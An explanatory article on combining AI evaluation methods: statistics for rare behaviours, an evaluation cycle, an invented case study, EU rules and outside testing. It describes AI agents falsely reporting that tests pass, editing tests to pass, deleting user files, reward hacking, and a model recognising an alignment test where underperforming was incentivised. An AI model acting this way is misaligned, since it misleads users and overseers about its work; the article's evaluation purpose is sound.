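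Such strict corrections make it harder to detect real but rare problems. For an early search, it may be better to limit the expected share of false findings with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The evaluator ranks the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank *k* whose p-value is at most 0.05*k*/*m*, and counts the first *k* results as findings. If the tests are independent, no more than 5% of these findings should be false on average.

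None of these corrections fixes the estimated rate itself. Suppose 200 behaviours each occur five times per 100,000 replies. In one sample of 100,000, the most frequent of them will probably appear about 12 times, just by chance. An evaluator who singles it out will report more than double its true rate, and in the next sample the count will probably be around five.

The remedy, as for any exploratory finding, is to settle the definition of the behaviour and then count it again in real conversations that weren't part of the search. The evaluator is then testing only one behaviour and doesn't need to correct for the other 199.

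The new sample also has to be large enough to be likely to include a rare failure. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 replies, 30,000 fresh replies have only a 26% chance of including a case, so finding none is weak evidence that the original was a fluke. A developer with a verified transcript of an agent deleting a user's files doesn't need a second case before fixing the problem, though they would need many more to estimate how often it happens.

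## How can the methods be combined in one evaluation programme?

One verified transcript of an agent deleting files shows that this failure can happen. Evaluators still need to find out how often it happens, what triggers it and how much it harms users, and no single method can answer all three questions. In a combined programme, they use each method for what it does well and follow up its findings with the others.

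### What can each method establish?

| Method | New types of behaviour | Prevalence | Worst case | Ability to do real work | Meaning relative to people | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | No | No | No | Partly | With a human baseline | No |
| Red-teaming by people | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Automated audit | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Deployment simulation | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
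| Task-based test | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | With a human baseline | No |
| Human baseline | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Uplift study | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Monitoring after release | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |

"Yes" means only that the method is among the best available for that purpose. Red-teaming gives a lower bound on the worst case, since a better attacker might do more damage. Deployment simulation measures prevalence only for fairly common behaviour in the kinds of conversation people already have. Most of the "Partly" entries in the first column depend on someone reading the transcripts.

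Combining methods doesn't help much where they share a blind spot.

| Shared blind spot | Methods it affects | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The judge doesn't recognise the failure | Automated audits, deployment simulation, monitoring, some task-based tests | People reading random transcripts, including ones the judge passed |
| The model recognises the test | Benchmarks, red-teaming, automated audits, task-based tests | Deployment simulation, monitoring |
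| People start using the model in a new way | Every method used before release | A limited release with close monitoring |
| The harm builds up over months | Every method used before release, including most uplift studies | Following users for longer |
| The failure is extremely rare | Every method | Targeted searches, and limits on the damage an agent can do |

The last remedy works even if testing fails. A sandbox protects a user's files from a mistake that no evaluator ever found.

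### The evaluation cycle

A newly noticed behaviour can go through eight steps:

1. Explore. People and automated auditors look through varied runs for anything odd, and some of the readers work without a list of known failures.
2. Define the behaviour. The definition should be clear enough that two people reading the same transcript would usually agree, even on borderline cases.
3. Validate the judge. People label a set of transcripts without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the evaluators compare the two.
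4. Measure the behaviour on fresh data.
5. Compare the model with people on the same tasks.
6. Write down a forecast of the rate in real use, with a range, a date and the version of the judge.
7. Check the forecast after release, using the same definition and judge.
8. Add the behaviour to the benchmark, and keep the test items out of training.

A developer shouldn't wait until step 8 to fix a dangerous failure. Some behaviours also don't need every step. For example, there is no point in comparing a model with people on a failure that people can't commit, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist.

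METR's model safety framework has separate parts for exploratory evaluation, open-ended red-teaming and the integration of findings. Integration is easy to neglect. An interesting transcript posted in a chat channel will probably not affect the release unless someone is responsible for defining and measuring what it shows.

### Why keep exploratory and confirmatory data apart?

Measuring a behaviour on the same transcripts in which evaluators found it inflates the estimated rate and also makes the definition and the judge look better than they are. Suppose a team finds 15 odd transcripts, rewords its definition until it covers all 15, and then adjusts the judge's instructions until the judge flags all 15. The judge now appears to catch every case, but it may miss half of the next 15 cases.

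The simplest protection is to set some data aside before anyone starts reading. The team should split the data by customer, since one customer's sessions tend to resemble each other. If the team looks at the reserved data and then changes the definition, that data becomes exploratory, and it needs a new reserve for the next measurement.

Reserving data can make the team miss a rare failure, because the only example may be in the unread part. The team can reduce this risk by exploring the reserved data once the measurement is finished.

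### A worked example

The company, the agent and all the numbers in this example are invented.

A company is preparing a new version of its coding agent. It has 40,000 recent sessions with the current version, from customers who agreed to let the company use them. Before anyone reads the sessions, the company sets aside those from 90% of the customers.

The team replays 2,000 of the exploratory sessions with the new version, using another model to simulate the tools. An engineer reading random transcripts finds one in which the agent reports that all tests pass, although it never ran them. The team searches for similar phrases and finds 14 more cases, mostly in projects with slow tests. The 15 cases make up 0.75% of the sessions, but the team doesn't report this as the rate, because it searched only for phrases it had thought of.

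The team decides to define the behaviour as the agent stating that the tests pass when it has not run them since its last change to the code. This includes an agent that runs the tests, edits a file and then reports success, but not one that writes "the tests should pass".

To validate the judge, engineers collect 100 sessions that show the behaviour and 1,000 that don't. The judge flags 90 of the 100 and 5 of the 1,000.

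The team then replays 10,000 reserved sessions. The judge flags 131 of them, and engineers check every flag and confirm 81. Because the judge catches about 90% of cases, the team estimates a total of 81 / 0.9 = 90 cases, or 0.9% of sessions. Allowing for chance in both figures, the range is about 0.7% to 1.1%. The current version's rate on the same sessions is 0.3%, so the new version is about three times as likely to give a false report.

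Next, the company has 40 programmers do five tasks each, all in projects with slow tests. The programmers say that tests passed without having run them in 2 of 200 tasks (1%), while the agent does so in 24 of 200 (12%). A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the programmers know the company is recording them, so they may be unusually careful.

The company had already decided to delay a release if more than 0.5% of sessions contained a false report of finished work. It therefore holds the new version back and trains it to report honestly. The judge might miss false reports that the retrained agent words differently, so engineers collect 20 new ones from it, and the judge catches 18. In another 10,000 reserved sessions, they confirm nine cases. Because the judge caught 90% of the new examples, they estimate that there are ten cases in total, or 0.1% of sessions.

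The team forecasts a rate of 0.1% for the first four weeks after release, with a range of 0.03% to 0.3%. The range is wider than chance alone would require because forecasts from replay are often off by a factor of two or more.

After release, the team examines 50,000 real sessions, confirms 180 cases and estimates a total of 200, or 0.4%. This is below the limit for delaying a release but four times the forecast and outside its range. When the team replays the same sessions in the simulator, the rate is 0.12%, so most of the forecast error comes from the simulator and not from changes in what customers ask for. Test commands usually finished in the simulator, while slow ones in real projects often hit a time limit. The comparison with people had already suggested that slow tests were a problem, so the team could have checked how the simulator handled them.

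Finally, the company builds a benchmark of 200 tasks, half of which have tests that hit a time limit. The scorer compares the agent's report with the log of its commands. The exploratory team moves on to behaviour this benchmark would miss, such as an agent editing the tests so that they pass and then running them.

### What if the methods disagree?

In the example, the agent gave false reports in 12% of one set of tasks and 0.9% of another. These results don't conflict, because only the first set consisted entirely of projects with slow tests. When two results seem to disagree, evaluators should check whether they concern the same situations, model version, safeguards and scaffold. They can then apply the same judge to both sets of transcripts, have people read a sample from each, and look for signs that the model recognised one of the evaluations as a test.

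If the methods still disagree, averaging their results rarely makes sense. A red-teamer's verified attack is no less dangerous because 100,000 ordinary replies were harmless. The evaluator should use the worst verified result to judge how bad the behaviour can get, and the data closest to real use to estimate how common it is.

Sometimes a model's behaviour is reassuring but its reasoning is not. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models. Apollo let GPT-5.5 learn that high scores might block its deployment, which gave it a reason to do badly. The model still answered correctly, but it showed at least moderate signs of recognising an alignment test in 52% of these samples, compared with none in the comparison samples. Its good behaviour is still evidence, but weaker evidence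 than it would have been without those signs.

A developer may also have to leave a question open. Anthropic tested whether a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without the usual refusals could run a campaign to influence people. The score fell within the range for one of the company's risk thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated. This is fair, but a developer who calls a result inconclusive should also specify what would settle the question and what precautions to take in the meantime. In this case, a trial with human participants would probably settle it.

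### Does agreement mean much if the judges are similar?

The methods may not be independent, which would weaken the case for combining them. Automated audits, deployment simulation and monitoring all rely on AI judges, often from the same model family and sometimes from the same family as the model under test. If these judges overlook the same failure, clean results from all three methods may be no stronger evidence than a clean result from one.

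Suppose each of three judges has a 20% chance of missing a new kind of failure. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If they always miss the same failures, the chance is still 20%.

One reply is that judges can be tested for bias. *Section 4b*, part of a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of whether Claude models rate a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so measurably, but for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 the effect was under 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. This is good evidence against one kind of favouritism in those two models, but the objection remains because an impartial judge can still miss a failure it has never learned to recognise.

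The methods put the model in different situations, so they can expose different failures even when they use the same judge. Some results don't depend on a judge's opinion. For example, a program can check whether an agent ran a command or deleted a file, and an uplift study can measure whether a person finished the job.

The objection is therefore strong when every method finds nothing, and much weaker when several methods find the same failure and people have confirmed it. Evaluators can measure how serious the problem is by giving judges from different companies the same set of known failures and counting the failures that every judge misses. They should also check the most serious failures with at least one method that doesn't use a language model.

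### How should a developer divide its budget?

There is no established formula for dividing a budget between testing for known failures and searching for unknown ones. Testing for known failures is easier to justify because someone can point to the last incident and a score that needs improving, whereas nobody can show what another week of exploration would have found.

It therefore makes sense to fix a minimum share for exploration in advance. Out of 100 staff days, a developer might start with 40 for testing known failures, 30 for exploration, 20 for defining and measuring what the explorers find, and 10 for checking forecasts after release. These figures are only an illustration, but setting aside time for follow-up is important because otherwise the explorers will produce a list of worrying anecdotes that nobody has time to investigate.

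The split of time between exploration and testing for known failures should change with the model. A small update to a familiar chatbot needs less exploration than an agent with new tools or a new kind of training. If several rounds of exploration find nothing new, the developer can move some of that time elsewhere, but it should first plant a few faults to check that its explorers can find them. Known failures also take less work to test once benchmarks for them exist.

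### What should a surprise do to a release?

A developer can't set a limit for a behaviour it hasn't thought of, but it can decide in advance how to respond to different degrees of harm.

| What the new behaviour could do | What follows one verified case |
|---|---|
| Cause serious harm that nobody can undo, such as deleting data that has no backup | The release stops until the developer understands the cause and has a safeguard that works |
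| Mislead users or waste their work | The release waits for a measured rate, and goes ahead only if the rate is below an agreed limit |
| Annoy users | The release goes ahead, and the behaviour joins the benchmark |

Agreeing on such rules early matters because people under pressure to launch can nearly always find a reason to treat a surprise as minor. The rules should also name the person who decides which row applies. Exploration has to finish early enough for the team to act on its findings, because if they discover something the night before a launch, they will probably only document it.

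An evaluation programme also needs a rule for vague worries like those of the GPT-4o testers. A developer could let any experienced tester ask for two days of investigation without first proving that there is a problem. This would cause some needless delays, which the developer could count to judge whether the rule is worth keeping.

### What does the EU require?

Under the safety chapter of the European Union's guidance for developers, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), evaluations must include open-ended testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". The chapter's examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks, task-based tests, red-teaming, uplift studies and simulations, but there is no rule on how much open-ended testing is enough.

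The requirement is also narrower than it sounds, because it is meant to help developers understand "systemic" risks, which are large-scale risks from the most capable models. Developers must always consider four of these: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The invented agent's false test reports would probably matter under the requirement only if the developer linked them to a risk such as loss of control.

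Other provisions correspond to later steps of the cycle. Developers must compare scores with human baselines where applicable, monitor models after release, and go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. Their safety margin must account for uncertainties such as how accurate similar past assessments were, which is a good reason to keep a record of forecasts. They must also give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. Five samples have only a 41% chance of including a behaviour that occurs in one run in ten, but the office can ask for more.

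The code is voluntary, but Article 55 of the AI Act legally requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, including with adversarial testing. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers that sign the code can show that they comply with the act by following the code. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the act, but have to show this in some other way. Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not a signatory.

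The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Enforcement starts in August 2027 for models that were already on the market when the rules began to apply in August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

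The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for the providers of the most advanced models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office has limited capacity to run its own tests, so for now it will probably have to rely heavily on what developers report. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for a safety unit of 100, in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

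### How one system card combines its methods

The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview is a good example of combining several methods in one assessment. Anthropic assessed the model's alignment before letting its staff use it widely, and monitored its behaviour during training. It then collected informal reports from people trying the model, scanned their sessions automatically, and ran tests for reward hacking.

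The main broad search was an automated audit. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, from the same third-party summary, reports 2,300 sessions from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, scored on roughly 30 dimensions. Running two sessions per scenario is a sensible way to cover many situations, but it gives little information about how often the model misbehaves in any one of them. Anthropic also used Petri to compare the model with those of other companies, commissioned outside testing, and examined the model's internal activity.

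According to *Section 4a*, Anthropic's overall conclusion in the card was that Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model so far by a significant margin, but also probably its greatest alignment-related risk. A model can be both because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. If harmful actions become half as common but each does three times the damage, the expected harm rises by 50%. A developer that tracked only the rate of misbehaviour would report an improvement and miss the increase in risk.

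### Outside evaluators and public measurement

Developers choose their own tests and have an interest in the results, so outside evaluators are a useful check. Under the EU code, developers must normally have qualified outsiders test a model before release, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or they can't find anyone suitable. The outsiders should have enough time (at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations) and, where appropriate, access to the model's reasoning and to a version with the fewest safeguards. If outsiders study a model after release, the developer normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 working days.

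OpenAI's playbook covers how outsiders should run and report their tests. It recommends that they first state which of three claims they are testing:

- For a claim about what a model can do, they should use the strongest realistic scaffold and budget.
- To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use the same scaffold or a fixed set of scaffolds.
- For a claim about safeguards, they should use the strongest attack that a realistic opponent could mount.

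These choices can change the result a lot. When UK AISI raised the token budget in a test of simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising, so the score was a lower bound on the model's ability.

The playbook also recommends checking transcripts every time for cheating, refusals, leaked answers, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the runs and METR stopped counting successes that came from reward hacking.

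This is sound advice for testing capabilities and safeguards, but a footnote leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment or propensity. That is a large gap, because unexpected behaviour often depends on what a model tends to do. OpenAI also has an obvious interest in how others test its models, though most of the playbook's advice would make weak evaluations easier to spot, whichever way they erred.

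Public measurement would involve many more people. Researchers could share test situations, transcripts and judging instructions in a form that others can rerun and recombine. A nurse who noticed something troubling in a published conversation about self-harm could define it in writing, and someone else could apply that definition to thousands of older transcripts. Outsiders could also challenge misleading tests and propose better ones.

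The main benefit of publishing transcripts and methods is that readers with different knowledge would examine the same behaviour, which reduces dependence on one company's list of concerns. But published tests can leak into training data, and some transcripts contain private or dangerous material. One compromise might be to publish most of the transcripts and methods, keep a private set of test situations for measurement, and replace that set regularly.

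### Has anyone tested a combined programme?

No published study appears to compare a full programme with a single method on the same budget. Researchers have compared individual methods, such as deployment simulation against a benchmark of difficult prompts, but these comparisons don't show how much an evaluator gains by using both.

The nearest evidence comes from AuditBench, where investigators who could chat with the model and also see the results of a Petri run did slightly worse on average than those who could only chat with it. A combined programme could have some people explore the model before they see anyone else's findings, which might keep them from being steered towards the wrong ideas.

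Researchers could test directly whether a combination of methods works better than a single one. They could plant different faults in, say, 20 models and give several teams the same number of days and the same computing budget. Some teams would use one method and others a combination, and the researchers would count the faults and false alarms each team reported. Since planted faults may differ from natural ones, researchers could also have the teams examine a real model before its release, and later check which teams had predicted the failures that users reported.
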